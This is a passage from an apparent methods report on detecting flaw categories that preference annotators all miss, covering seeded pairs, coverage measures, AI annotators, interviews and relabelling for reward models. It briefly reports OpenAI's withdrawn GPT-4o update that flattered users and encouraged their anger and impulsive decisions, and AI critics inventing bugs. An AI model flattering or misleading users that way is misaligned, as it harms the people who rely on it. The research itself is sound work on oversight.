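A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures both high annotator agreement and a missed category in the same preference data. Researchers have observed low sensitivity and high agreement separately. It is arithmetically possible for the two to occur together, but how often they do in real preference datasets is unknown.

Part of the difficulty is that little suitable data exists. *Whose Gold?* (2026) set out to compare groups of annotators and found few preference datasets that keep each annotator's labels. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 gives combined scores without identifying the annotators. MultiPref is more useful because two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 pairs.

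Even there, the experts' labels can't be treated as correct by default, because the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. A more promising starting point would be the pairs on which both crowdworkers chose one response and both experts chose the other. Specialists could read these pairs to find out what the crowdworkers overlooked, then test the suspected category with new seeded pairs.

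### Coverage measures that a shared miss can fool

Researchers often measure coverage without seeded examples. A common measure is the share of items that annotators can label without using "Other". *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which images and text mislead people on social media. Two of the researchers applied the list to 100 posts. One used "Other mechanism" once and the other used it three times. The researchers say this confirms high coverage, but the two annotators agreed on the mechanism for only 65.2 percent of posts.

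A low share of "Other" labels may just mean that one category is very broad. In *MISSCI*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to classify the faulty reasoning in health claims that misrepresent scientific papers. They later moved every "Other" label into an existing category. This was always possible because nearly every claim that misrepresents a paper ignores something in it, and so could be labelled a "fallacy of exclusion".

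If every annotator misses a failure, none of them will label it "Other", because they have to notice that something is wrong before they can decide that it doesn't fit the list. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used AI to classify failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. The AI annotator put only 10 conversations in the catch-all category, "the mystery failure", which they say suggests relatively few blind spots. But if the annotator didn't notice a failure, it would have recorded that conversation as having none.

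Another measure is the share of available categories that annotators use at least once. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, report values from 85.9 to 98.1 percent for AI annotators who applied AI-generated categories to software engineering material. They added this measure because annotators can agree often while using only a few categories. The measure can reveal that a category is never used, although that category may not occur in the data. A category counts as used even if an annotator applies it only once and by mistake.

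Glockner and colleagues also measured what share of the faults each annotator found. On 70 arguments that three annotators had all completed, each identified 72.5 percent on average. They missed more than a quarter, which is a lot, especially since they were working from fact-checkers' articles that explained what was wrong with the claims. But this is not preference data, and the full list of faults was compiled from what these annotators found, so a fault that all three missed can't lower the score. With three annotators, the average can't fall below 33 percent, even if no two of them find the same fault.

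If the annotators found faults independently and all faults were equally hard to find, a score of 72.5 percent would mean that each annotator found about 71 percent of all the faults and that their combined list missed only 2 or 3 percent. Neither assumption holds when the annotators all miss the same faults, so the list could omit an entire category without changing the score.

Suppose 100 responses in the family advice dataset contain unsupported claims about other people and annotators recognise none of them. They notice flaws in the other five categories and find a suitable label for each. The measures would then give these results:

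| Measure | If the form asks about unsupported claims | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported flaws not marked "Other" | 100% | 100% |
| Share of categories ever used | 83% (5 of 6) | 100% (5 of 5) |
| Share of the annotators' combined list that each one finds | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Sensitivity on 30 seeded pairs for this category | 0% | 0%, if the developer thinks to test it |

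Seeded pairs, in which one response contains a deliberate flaw, show most clearly when annotators fail to recognise a category, but only if someone already suspects that category and the specialists can recognise it. Specialists who also fail to recognise it will judge the seeded responses to be free of flaws and reject them, or will never think to create them.

### AI annotators

A developer can give the same seeded pairs to AI annotators, but small changes in the instructions may affect what they report. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) examined what happens when a prompt suggests how many language errors a passage contains. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported one without a suggested number and six when the prompt suggested six, including several that weren't really errors. In another passage with four errors, a Claude model reported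 11 without a suggestion and two when the prompt suggested two. These are selected cases, and in a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported fewer errors than the prompt suggested. Still, a test prompt shouldn't reveal how many flaws there are, and its wording should match the developer's ordinary annotation prompt.

The developer should record which flaws each model misses as well as how many. Suppose two models each detect 60 of 100 seeded flaws. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss about 16, but if they miss the same 40, the second model finds nothing that the first one missed. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies make correlated errors, which is a good reason to check for shared misses before treating several models as independent annotators.

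AI judges can do well on categories that lay people often miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 applied the same rubric as the clinically trained raters. Their weighted kappas with the average expert rating ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 across soothing, reframing and endorsing. For endorsing, they were 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the average lay rating.

The two experts had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on endorsement, but this doesn't mean the models were better judges. Averaging two experts' ratings removes some of their individual errors, which makes the average easier to match. The researchers had also used Qwen's own scores to choose responses with a wide range of endorsement, which tends to raise kappa. We can't tell from the kappas how many of the 30 confirmed endorsements each model would have missed.

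The models agreed with each other more closely on endorsement, at 0.75, than either did with the experts, but shared errors aren't needed to explain this. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, two models with unrelated errors should agree at about 0.72 after allowing for how much the experts disagreed. The expected figure would be only about 0.63 × 0.65, or 0.41, if the experts' average were exact, which it is far from being. The sample is too small to settle whether the models share errors. These figures also can't show flaws that the models and the experts all missed, and the researchers warn that AI judges may have the same blind spots as the models whose responses they evaluate.

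Giving AI annotators the same summary can make their judgments more alike. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 look for failures in the same conversations. The two models agreed on 86 percent of cases when they read only the transcripts. The researchers then had three models, including these two, check each conversation for 63 specific signals, such as a user expressing frustration. Agreement rose to 94 percent when the two annotators saw only a summary of those signals, and to 91 percent when they saw both the summary and the transcript.

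Potts and Sudhof chose the summaries because they produced the highest agreement. The summaries may have removed much of the random variation, but they also make both annotators depend on the same list of signals and the same readings of the conversation. If the summary leaves out a failure, neither annotator can recover it from the transcript. Seeding conversations with known failures and running both methods would show whether the summaries improved detection or only made the annotators agree more.

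A similar problem can affect preference labels for reward models. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared four AI judges and found that replacing one with another made little difference to the resulting preference pairs. The judges agreed 84.3 percent of the time on whether a response was faithful to its source documents. But 86 percent of responses had the label "fully supported", so judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 75 percent of the time.

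Switching judges can't correct a label if all four accept the same legal claim that the source documents don't support. To test for this, a lawyer could add such claims to some of the responses. A person should write at least some of them, because a model asked to plant flaws may produce only the kinds that it and similar models can already detect.

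## Using interviews and discussion to find missing categories

Seeded pairs can show that annotators miss a flaw, but somebody has to suspect the flaw before planting it. Interviews and discussions can suggest which flaws to plant. A developer asks annotators, specialists or people affected by the responses what they noticed and what they would have wanted, then compares their answers with the categories on the annotation form. Any missing categories found this way still need testing, because people can be wrong about what influenced them and a dozen conversations can't show how often annotators miss something.

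### What annotators read and how they explain it

Survey researchers use cognitive interviews to find out whether people understand a question as its author intended. The interviewer asks an annotator to put the question in her own words and explain how she chose her answer. This is a good way to catch private interpretations. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can pass any consistency check, but she will probably reveal her reading if asked what the word means to her.

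An annotator who thinks aloud says whatever passes through her mind while she compares the responses, so the researcher hears about flaws that she noticed and then forgot or dismissed. But people may read more carefully with a listener present than they do at work.

Interviews and discussion don't help much with a sentence the annotator never read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people read while they labelled 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. The software blurred all the text, and annotators uncovered it by moving the mouse. This is a cheaper substitute for eye tracking, which requires special equipment and in-person participants.

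On average, annotators lingered on 55 percent of the words in the responses. This figure understates how much they read, because readers pass over words like "the" too quickly for the software to count them. But the words they skipped were concentrated near the ends of responses, especially the responses they rejected. Several annotators could therefore miss a flaw in the last paragraph for the same reason.

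Annotators who agreed had covered 58 percent of the words and those who disagreed had covered 57 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers take this to mean that skimming does not necessarily harm annotation quality. The comparison can't show that, because two people who both skip the last paragraph of a response will tend to agree about it when its only flaw is in that paragraph. Agreement was also low throughout, with an alpha of 0.25.

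Uncovering text with a mouse slows people down, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items, where skipping may be worse. Uncovering a sentence also doesn't prove that someone took it in. But the recordings can separate two problems that look the same in the labels. If annotators never uncovered the unsupported claim about the sister, they may need more time or shorter responses. If they read it and said nothing, they probably didn't recognise it as a flaw or didn't think it mattered.

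Written reasons cost much less to collect than interviews, so a developer can collect them for every label. Their value depends on how annotators are asked for them. De Langis and colleagues offered five options: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or "Other". In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test language models, six annotators compared responses on seven dimensions, including clarity and tone, but gave no written reasons. The researchers also told them that correctness was not the criterion. This made sense for a study of how well responses suit a particular user, but the answers could not reveal any dimension beyond those seven.

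*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which compares the actions of AI agents that handle private information, asks annotators to explain their labels in their own words. An AI judge flags vague explanations, and the researchers review annotators with many flags and remove those whose work is poor. They also review labels marked "unsure" and drop them. Both steps probably remove a lot of careless work. But someone looking for missing categories should read those explanations before discarding them, since an annotator may be unsure because she noticed something the guidelines don't cover.

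### Discussion among annotators

Discussion between annotators can reveal a flaw that only one of them saw. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 models by giving them harmless sentences to complete, such as "Mohammed got into the plane to", and varying the name. Two people labelled each of 21,504 outputs as an answer, a refusal or one of four other types. They disagreed on an average of 6 percent of labels, and a third person settled the disagreements.

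For one of the models, the researchers counted 93 disagreements over whether a response was a partial answer or a failure to answer, 66 over whether it was a full or a partial answer, and 45 over whether it was an ordinary or a harmful refusal. They found another type of disagreement through discussion rather than in their records, and they give no count for it. In one output, Tanaka had never visited Lebanon because he was "too busy with his job as a ninja". An annotator with an East Asian background considered this harmful, but a North African annotator had not flagged it.

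The example is a single anecdote, and one annotator did see the stereotype, so it isn't a case of every annotator missing the same thing. The annotators were the researchers themselves, who had more time and reason to talk than hired annotators usually do. But the example shows that finding a problem can depend on who judges the item. If two people who overlooked the stereotype had labelled that output, they would have agreed, and no disagreement would have prompted them to discuss it.

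Labeling outputs from a second model also helped the team find a missing category. They began with five labels because a first look at Llama 2's outputs showed nothing openly toxic. They added a sixth, "harmful answer", only after they started on the older Llama 1, which produced open insults about women and Jews. They then applied the new label to a handful of Llama 2 outputs. More discussion of the Llama 2 outputs alone might not have produced that category.

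*HarmPot* (2024) set out to label how likely social media posts in India were to lead to physical violence. Three annotators rated about 500 posts in a trial, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25. The team clarified the guidelines, added some categories and merged others, and agreement rose to 0.53 in a further trial. They then held group discussions about the remaining disagreements, found most of them reasonable and decided to publish every annotator's labels instead of pushing for more agreement.

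That decision fits a target on which people legitimately differ. However, the rise from 0.25 to 0.53 came before the group discussions, so it is not evidence that discussion works, and *HarmPot* names no category that the discussions uncovered. Because the discussions were about disagreements, they were also unlikely to reveal anything that all three annotators had missed. One of the earlier changes merged race, ethnicity and nationality into a single category, "Descent", which may have reduced coverage. Nobody can tell from the merged labels whether annotators recognise hostility about nationality but overlook hostility about race.

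### Review by the people affected

People who live with the consequences of a flaw may recognise it when other annotators don't. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) looked for ways language models harm disabled people, and deliberately did not start from an existing list. Specialists in provoking failures from AI systems worked with disabled people to test several models, and more than 100 disabled people took part in five one-hour online workshops. Five further sessions reduced the results to twelve categories. The team kept a category only if it appeared in real outputs and meant something to the people it affected, and disabled contributors could in effect veto it.

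Some of the resulting categories would be hard for an outsider to think of. In one example, a user with agoraphobia says she feels unsafe leaving the house and asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. An annotator who checks for accuracy and completeness may well prefer a thorough list, since she asked for one, but it strengthens her fear. Kim and colleagues call this behaviour reinforcement. They also ran two automatic classifiers of harmful content, which flagged only 1 and 2 percent of the responses that annotators had labelled harmful.

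Annotators who were given the categories still often disagreed about how to apply them. Four annotators with experience of disability judged 525 responses, two to each response, and their average kappa was 0.31. Kappa was 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) and 0.09 for pity. Kim and colleagues think disabled people really do disagree about these harms, because annotators using the same guidelines agreed much more about physical harm and stereotyping. That may be right, but the guidelines could also have been clearer about physical harm than about pity. The figures for erasure and pity are also very imprecise, because each is based on only about 30 responses.

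The annotators disagreed on 143 responses, so a fifth person, who had experience of testing AI systems but not of disability, decided the labels. This adjudicator judged 57 of the responses harmful and 86 safe. Nearly half of the 124 responses labelled harmful therefore depend on one person's decision. Kim and colleagues report that the adjudicator flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. The 86 responses judged safe may be the most interesting in the dataset for finding missed flaws, because an annotator with experience of disability objected to each one.

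The study doesn't show how many of the twelve categories an ordinary team would have missed, because no such team made a list for comparison. The workshop participants came from a network of disabled employees, who may have different concerns from disabled people without jobs. The labels apply to single responses, so it is unclear how often these harms would change a choice between two responses.

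### An interview protocol

The following protocol is for the family advice dataset. It assumes twelve interviews of about 45 minutes, each covering six pairs.

Four of the six should be pairs on which all the annotators agreed, because a category that every annotator misses causes no disagreement. Some datasets contain only unanimous items. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether AI systems apply a remembered preference only when it is appropriate, used three annotators per item and kept only the items on which all three agreed. It excluded cases such as a formal message whose unusual format might seem readable to one person and out of place to another. This made the answers clearer, but anyone who later checks the published items for a missing category can't examine the disputed ones.

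If every interview uses different pairs, twelve interviews cover 48 unanimous pairs. A flaw that occurs in 10 percent of pairs will appear about five times. For a flaw that occurs in 1 percent, the chance that none of the 48 contains it is 0.99⁴⁸, or 62 percent. Some of the pairs should therefore come from messages where bad advice would do serious harm, such as those about ending contact with a relative or confronting a violent one.

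The annotator labels all six pairs as usual before the interviewer asks any questions. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators similarly commit to a judgment before they see an analysis meant to make the comparison easier, and they may then revise their answers.

The interviewer then asks for reasons without naming a category, because finding a flaw is much harder than responding to one that someone has pointed out. In *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in language models by giving them research plans that left out or blurred one important detail. GPT-5.6 Sol successfully asked for the missing information 13.6 percent of the time when it had to find the gap itself and 80.6 percent of the time when the researchers described the gap. The difference may not be the same size in people, but an interviewer who opens by asking about unsupported claims learns only whether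 annotators can respond to that flaw once it has been named.

| Stage | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Understanding | "What was this person asking for?" "What did you take the question on the form to mean?" |
| Reasons | "What made you choose that response?" "Was there anything about it you didn't like?" |
| Free list | "What could make a reply to a message like this better or worse?" |
| Contrast | "Here is another reply. What, if anything, is different about it?" "Would you still make the same choice?" |
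| Named category | "Did you think about whether the reply relies on something the user hasn't shown?" |

If the developer already suspects that a particular category is missing, the contrasting response should differ from the original only in that respect. To look for categories that nobody suspects, the developer can ask someone outside the project, such as a family mediator, to rewrite a response as she thinks best. The interviewer then asks annotators what changed and whether the change is an improvement. A few pairs of responses should differ only in a trivial detail, to show how readily annotators treat any change as important.

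The excerpt below is invented. It concerns the pair about the sister, and the annotator has chosen response A.

| Interviewer | Annotator | Coder's note |
|---|---|---|
| "What made you choose that response?" | "She wanted a message and it wrote one. It's kind, too. I could send that." | Unprompted: does what the user asked, kind tone |
| "What do you know about the sister?" | "She's never cared about her. She forgot her birthday." | Repeats the user's claim as a fact |
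| "Here is another version of the reply. What, if anything, is different?" | "This one says she feels her sister doesn't care. The other one just says it. I suppose we've only heard one side." | After contrast: unsupported claim about another person |
| "Would you still make the same choice?" | "Probably. I'd still want the message. But I'd want it to ask me what else had happened." | Keeps her label. Possible new category: fails to ask for missing information |

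The interviewer asks about the sister without mentioning a flaw, yet the annotator's answer suggests why she missed one. Her last answer also provides a candidate category that the developer wasn't looking for, since the form has no question about whether a response asks for information it needs.

Two people should code the interviews separately. For each category, they record whether the annotator raised it unprompted, after a contrast, only when the interviewer named it, or not at all. They record anything that doesn't fit the existing list in the annotator's own words before grouping it, because otherwise they may force a new flaw into an old category. If annotators often mention an unlisted flaw unprompted, the form needs another question. If they see it only in a contrast, they understand the flaw but don't look for it.

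After the interviews, four to six of the annotators can discuss some of the same pairs together, including pairs on which all annotators agreed. Each should write down their reasons first, so that a confident speaker doesn't influence what the others remember noticing. Counsellors and people who have been through a family estrangement should meet separately from the annotators, at least at first, because the annotators may defer to them.

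### When to stop

Interviewers usually stop when new interviews add no categories, a point researchers call saturation. This is a practical rule, but saturation is only weak evidence that the list of categories is complete. If one annotator in four would raise a category, the chance that twelve interviews all miss it is 0.75¹², or about 3 percent. If only one in ten would raise it, the chance is 28 percent, and if nobody would, more interviews of the same kind can't help. A short run with nothing new is even weaker evidence, because three interviews in a row have a 42 percent chance of missing a category that one annotator in four would raise.

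Sun, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Are Akpans Trick or Treat*, asked crowdworkers whether AI assistants' responses were relevant and coherent, whether they were useful, and whether they were informative. The researchers then asked whether these three dimensions covered everything the workers considered when judging helpfulness, and promised a bonus for new ones. The workers added nothing for about 94 percent of responses, and the researchers concluded that their dimensions had reached saturation.

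Asking the question and paying for answers was a good idea that few projects seem to have tried. But none of the three dimensions covers factual accuracy, which the researchers acknowledge they never checked. One of the questions they list as having helpful answers is about a radio transmitter in Luxembourg. GPT-3 gives a frequency of about 235 kHz and ChatGPT gives 153 kHz, so at least one of them is probably wrong. The workers may have considered accuracy part of being useful, or not thought of it because they couldn't check it. Either way, the 6 percent of responses in which workers suggested something deserved more attention than the 94 percent in which they didn't.

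A developer can get a rough idea of how many categories remain by comparing two lists drawn up separately. Suppose the annotators' interviews produce 12 categories and the counsellors' produce 10, with 8 in common. The annotators found 8 of the counsellors' 10, or 80 percent. If they found the same share of all the categories there are, their 12 are 80 percent of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

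Together, the two groups named 12 + 10 - 8 = 14 categories, so by this estimate one is still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate assumes that a category on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. When both groups tend to miss the same categories, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low. If there were five more categories that neither group could recognise, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 15. The estimate is also too low when some categories are harder to think of than others. Suppose there are 20 categories, half easy and half hard, and each group names an easy one with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.2. Each list will have about 11 categories and about 8.5 will match, which gives an estimate of about 14.

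The estimate can also be too high. This happens if counsellors mainly name clinical risks and annotators mainly name problems of style, because few categories will match. The estimate also depends on how coders separate categories. If they decide that "cold" and "unkind" are different categories, the number in common may fall from 8 to 7, which raises the estimate to 17. The formula is most useful when it gives a total well above the number of categories found, because the developer then knows that the search is incomplete. An estimate close to that number does not show that the search is finished.

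When interviews stop producing new categories, interviewing different people or using different material is probably more productive than repeating the same interviews. Chehbouni and colleagues needed a different model's outputs to arrive at their sixth label. For the family advice dataset, the developer could interview people who are estranged from a relative, or show annotators messages written from the sister's point of view.

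### What people cannot tell an interviewer

People can't report a category they don't have. If nobody on a project has ever thought about whether a reply takes one side of a family quarrel, asking them for reasons will not produce the idea. Any single group has this limitation, so the protocol includes contrasting responses and outsiders. However, people who lack a name for a flaw may still notice that something is wrong.

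OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that testers sometimes notice problems that planned evaluations miss. In April 2025, the company released an update to this ChatGPT model and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that its automated evaluations generally looked good and that users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during internal testing, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

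The case concerned release testing and user feedback, so it doesn't show that agreement between annotators hid a missed category. The account is also OpenAI's own, written afterwards. Testers probably express vague unease about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and hindsight makes it easy to pick out the remark that was right. Still, an interviewer should follow up on an answer like "slightly off". Asking the testers to compare the old and new responses side by side and point to the sentences that bothered them might have given OpenAI something it could test.

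People may also give reasons that aren't the real ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied that position could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often can't observe what caused their judgments, and instead give a reason that sounds plausible.

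An annotator who says she chose a response for its accuracy may likewise have been swayed by its headings. Psychologists have since argued about how far the finding extends. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), defended reports of what people are thinking at the time but were more doubtful about explanations given afterwards. That is a reason to have some annotators think aloud as they choose, instead of relying only on later explanations.

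An annotator's mistaken explanation of her choice does less harm when a developer uses it to find missing categories than when the developer uses it to show that none are missing. If she says she disliked how response A accepts the user's story, the developer should test that category even if it had nothing to do with her choice. However, twelve annotators all saying they check for unsupported claims is very little evidence that they do.

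Interviewers can also suggest answers. An annotator asked about unsupported claims may agree that she noticed one, out of politeness or because it now seems obvious. The coders should therefore never count answers to the final stage of questions as recognition. It also helps if the interviewer doesn't know which categories the developer suspects until that stage. The trivial contrasts indicate roughly how large this effect is. If annotators call a change of greeting important almost as often as they call the unsupported claim important, the interview has mostly measured their willingness to agree.

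One interview is enough to show that a category exists, but twelve are too few to estimate how many annotators miss it. Similarly, Harvey and colleagues' ten interviews can show that some managers pursue agreement for its own sake, but not how many do. If three of twelve annotators raise a flaw unprompted, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all annotators who would do so runs from about 9 to 53 percent. That interval assumes the twelve were chosen at random, and volunteers who are happy to talk for 45 minutes may well be more attentive than the rest.

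### Comparing stated reasons with what the labels reward

A developer can check what annotators say about their choices against the choices themselves. Researchers have recently begun to automate this check. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that turns each text into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. An earlier project with a similar method, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, described the features in plain language, for example "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", and selected those that best predicted which response annotators chose.

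In six well-known preference datasets, just five to ten concepts accounted for much of what could be predicted about the labels. If annotators in an interview talk mainly about accuracy and usefulness, but headings predict their choices, the developer has good reason to doubt their explanation. An experiment can then determine whether headings affect their choices by showing them the same text with and without headings.

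Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the paired responses differ, from the preferences annotators actually expressed. This distinction helps in finding missing categories. If a feature often differs between the two responses but doesn't affect the choice, annotators either overlook it or don't care about it.

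Suppose the family advice dataset has 300 pairs in which exactly one response presents the user's view of a relative as fact. If annotators chose that response 150 times, the labels show no preference for or against the habit. If annotators also told interviewers that they would always mark such a response down, they are probably failing to notice it, and the developer should test the category with seeded pairs. If they chose the response 180 times, they may like having their view confirmed, or such responses may be warmer. Comparing only pairs whose two responses are similar in warmth and length would help distinguish these explanations, though other differences could still affect the choices.

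The descriptions need checking as well. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds features of this kind into the reward model. The features were too numerous for people to interpret, so the researchers had GPT-4o read the texts that activate each one and describe what they had in common. They called a feature positive if it was more active in responses that people preferred, and say that positive features often reflect desirable behaviour such as ethical reasoning and factual accuracy. But a feature that GPT-4o describes as factual accuracy may respond to text that only looks accurate because it has precise numbers and a confident tone. To find out, someone would have to test the feature on confident false statements.

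Automatic discovery can also miss categories. It finds a category only if the responses differ in that way often enough and the network represents the difference. Headings can be identified from the response alone, but identifying an unsupported claim requires the user's message, because the same sentence about the sister would be reasonable if the user had described years of neglect. A method that analyses responses without the user's message could easily miss this category, and a language model that shares the annotators' habits might describe the relevant feature as "supportive".

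## Correcting the labels and choosing which ones train the reward model

Suppose seeded pairs and interviews show that annotators of the family advice dataset rarely notice unsupported claims about other people. The developer can rewrite the instructions, change the form, bring in specialists or give the annotators help. It must also decide what to do with the existing labels. The developer needs to know the cause before choosing a fix, because clearer instructions will help annotators who misunderstood the question but not those who understood it and can't spot the flaw.

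### Finding the cause

In addition to their ten interviews, Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 papers on annotation quality published between 1972 and 2026. They sort annotation problems by source, because problems that look the same in the labels can need different remedies. The examples in the last column are from the family advice dataset.

| Source | What goes wrong | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
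| Error | The annotator doesn't follow the instructions | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or remove them | A tired annotator skips the question about danger |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't say enough to settle the label | Improve the instructions or the categories | "Unsupported" could mean unproven or just one-sided |
| Impossibility | The material doesn't contain enough information | Process the data again or remove the item | The form shows only the last message of a long conversation |
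| Subjectivity | The label depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or assumptions | Improve the instructions or the categories | Annotators differ on whether ending contact with a sister can be healthy |
| Identity | The annotator isn't from the intended group | Remove annotators from outside the group | A worker has a chatbot answer questions about his own preferences |

They suggest telling these sources apart by having annotators label some items twice and letting them mark an item as impossible to judge. Few researchers have annotators label items twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, only 56 of which reported whether annotators repeated their own labels.

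A shared miss can come from any of the first three sources. It is error if the form asks about unsupported claims and everyone rushes past the question, and ambiguity if the instructions never mention such claims. *PrivacyAlign* has an example close to impossibility. Its annotators marked whether an AI agent's message left out information the task needed, but they saw only the two messages, not the records the agent had read. In practice they mostly judged each message by what the other contained, so they would have had trouble noticing a detail missing from both.

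The list fits less well when careful annotators miss a flaw even though the instructions are clear and the response contains everything they need. Harvey and colleagues would presumably call this error, since they count good-faith mistakes as error. But retraining works only if the trainer can recognise the flaw, and removing the worst annotators doesn't help when all of them miss it. The list also classifies problems that somebody has already found, usually by comparing labels with one another or with reference answers, and both comparisons can fail to reveal a mistake that annotators share.

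Teams rely on agreement because it satisfies reviewers, is easy to calculate and needs no correct answers. One interviewee had helped label trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team couldn't decide whether an interrupted exchange about a woman's sex life counted as one reference or three, so they switched to labelling longer passages, expecting agreement to rise. The labels then recorded a single reference where people in court had heard several, although she thought the repetition mattered. All ten interviewees held research posts in North America, and commercial labelling may involve different compromises.

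### Changing the instructions, the form or the people

New instructions are the cheapest remedy, but they can change what annotators believe about the assistant as well as what they notice. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which simple interventions changed people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities, and those beliefs significantly affected their preferences. In the family advice dataset, reminding annotators that the assistant knows only what the user wrote might make them more wary of its claims about the sister. Telling them that most users just want to vent might make them less wary. Either sentence could change the labels, even though neither mentions a flaw. The developer should therefore run seeded pairs before and after any change to the instructions. These should include clean responses and flaws from other categories,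 in case annotators start reporting the new flaw where it is absent or stop looking for the old ones.

Instructions can also differ from pair to pair. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a guideline for each pair, which annotators checked and edited. Annotators also had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. Searching and running code are good ways to find flaws that nobody can detect just by reading. But if the guideline for the pair about the sister doesn't mention unsupported claims, it draws the annotator's attention to other things, and she can correct the guideline only if she notices the omission.

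Later stages of the same process could spread a miss that the human labels share. The researchers gave AI annotators similar human-labelled pairs as examples, searched for new data resembling the pairs on which the reward model contradicted human labels, and finally kept other pairs without relabelling them if the reward model was confident enough. If the human labels share a miss, the AI annotators learn from bad examples. The reward model agrees with the labels on the affected pairs, so the search doesn't look for more pairs like them, and similar pairs keep their labels because the model is confident about them. Roughly 25 million of the curated dataset's 26 million pairs come from the stage without human annotators.

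Asking annotators a separate question about each category makes them consider it and records their answers, but those answers may still not be used to train the reward model. PrivacyAlign asked its annotators about omissions, but the researchers left the answers out when they trained their reward model. Annotators had flagged omissions in only 16.7 percent of their answers in the training set, which the researchers considered too few to learn from. The answers were also unreliable. Annotators agreed on 75.8 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.12, and at those rates a second annotator would flag only about 27 percent of the omissions flagged by the first.

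When annotators can't recognise a flaw even after training, specialists have to judge it. Seven of Harvey and colleagues' ten interviewees said they lacked the money or time to use experts regularly. Annotators' answers to a separate question can make specialists more affordable by identifying which pairs they should read. Suppose annotators ignore the hidden flaw when they choose, as at r = 0 in the 1,000-pair example, but when asked about it, detect it at the rates that *What Users Cannot See* found for endorsement. They would flag 60 of the 100 flawed pairs and 126 of the 900 others, so counsellors would read 186 pairs instead of 1,000. If counsellors choose correctly 90 percent of the time, the share of flawed pairs labelled correctly rises from 10 to 58 percent. Because this process misses the other 40 flawed pairs, counsellors should also read a random sample of the 814 unflagged pairs,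 about one in 20 of which is flawed.

Specialists bring the habits of their profession to labelling. Counsellors, for example, may favour whichever response recommends counselling, and the reward model would learn this along with their caution about the sister. Under the specification for this dataset, counsellors say whether a flaw is present, and people who use the assistant decide how much it matters. Letting counsellors choose the better response, as in the calculation above, would change the target from the users' judgement of how much a flaw matters to the counsellors' judgement.

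### Help from an AI system

An AI system can point out things an annotator might overlook. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers tested this by training a language model to critique code from ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63 percent of cases. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", although most of that data wasn't code. But it also invented bugs, which can mislead a reviewer who would otherwise have been right. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer invented ones. Today's models are far more capable, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but invented flaws are still a risk.

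PrivacyAlign tried to give annotators the benefit of AI help without letting it sway their judgments. Each annotator submitted her answers, then saw an AI-written comparison of the two messages and could revise her answers. The comparison listed the information in the messages, including which details appeared in only one of them, but did not judge privacy or relevance.

This procedure protects her first answer, but her final answer can still depend on which details the AI listed, and comparing two messages can't reveal a necessary detail that both leave out. Harvey and colleagues also cite research in which people working alongside a language model adopted its labels even when they would have labelled differently on their own. A developer should report how many answers annotators changed.

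Giving judges the same notes can also raise their agreement more than their accuracy. In PrivacyAlign, four AI judges looked for leaks of private information with and without notes from human annotators. The notes raised the average kappa between the judges from 0.47 to 0.71. In a separate sample of 60 responses, notes on the other message in the pair raised the judges' average kappa with the researchers' own labels only from 0.45 to 0.54. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but the judges probably agreed more partly because they had read the same notes.

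A developer can test whether annotators check the AI's warnings by including some false ones about responses that have no problems. If the false warnings change nearly as many labels as the true ones do, annotators are largely accepting the warnings without checking them.

### Training on labels with different levels of agreement

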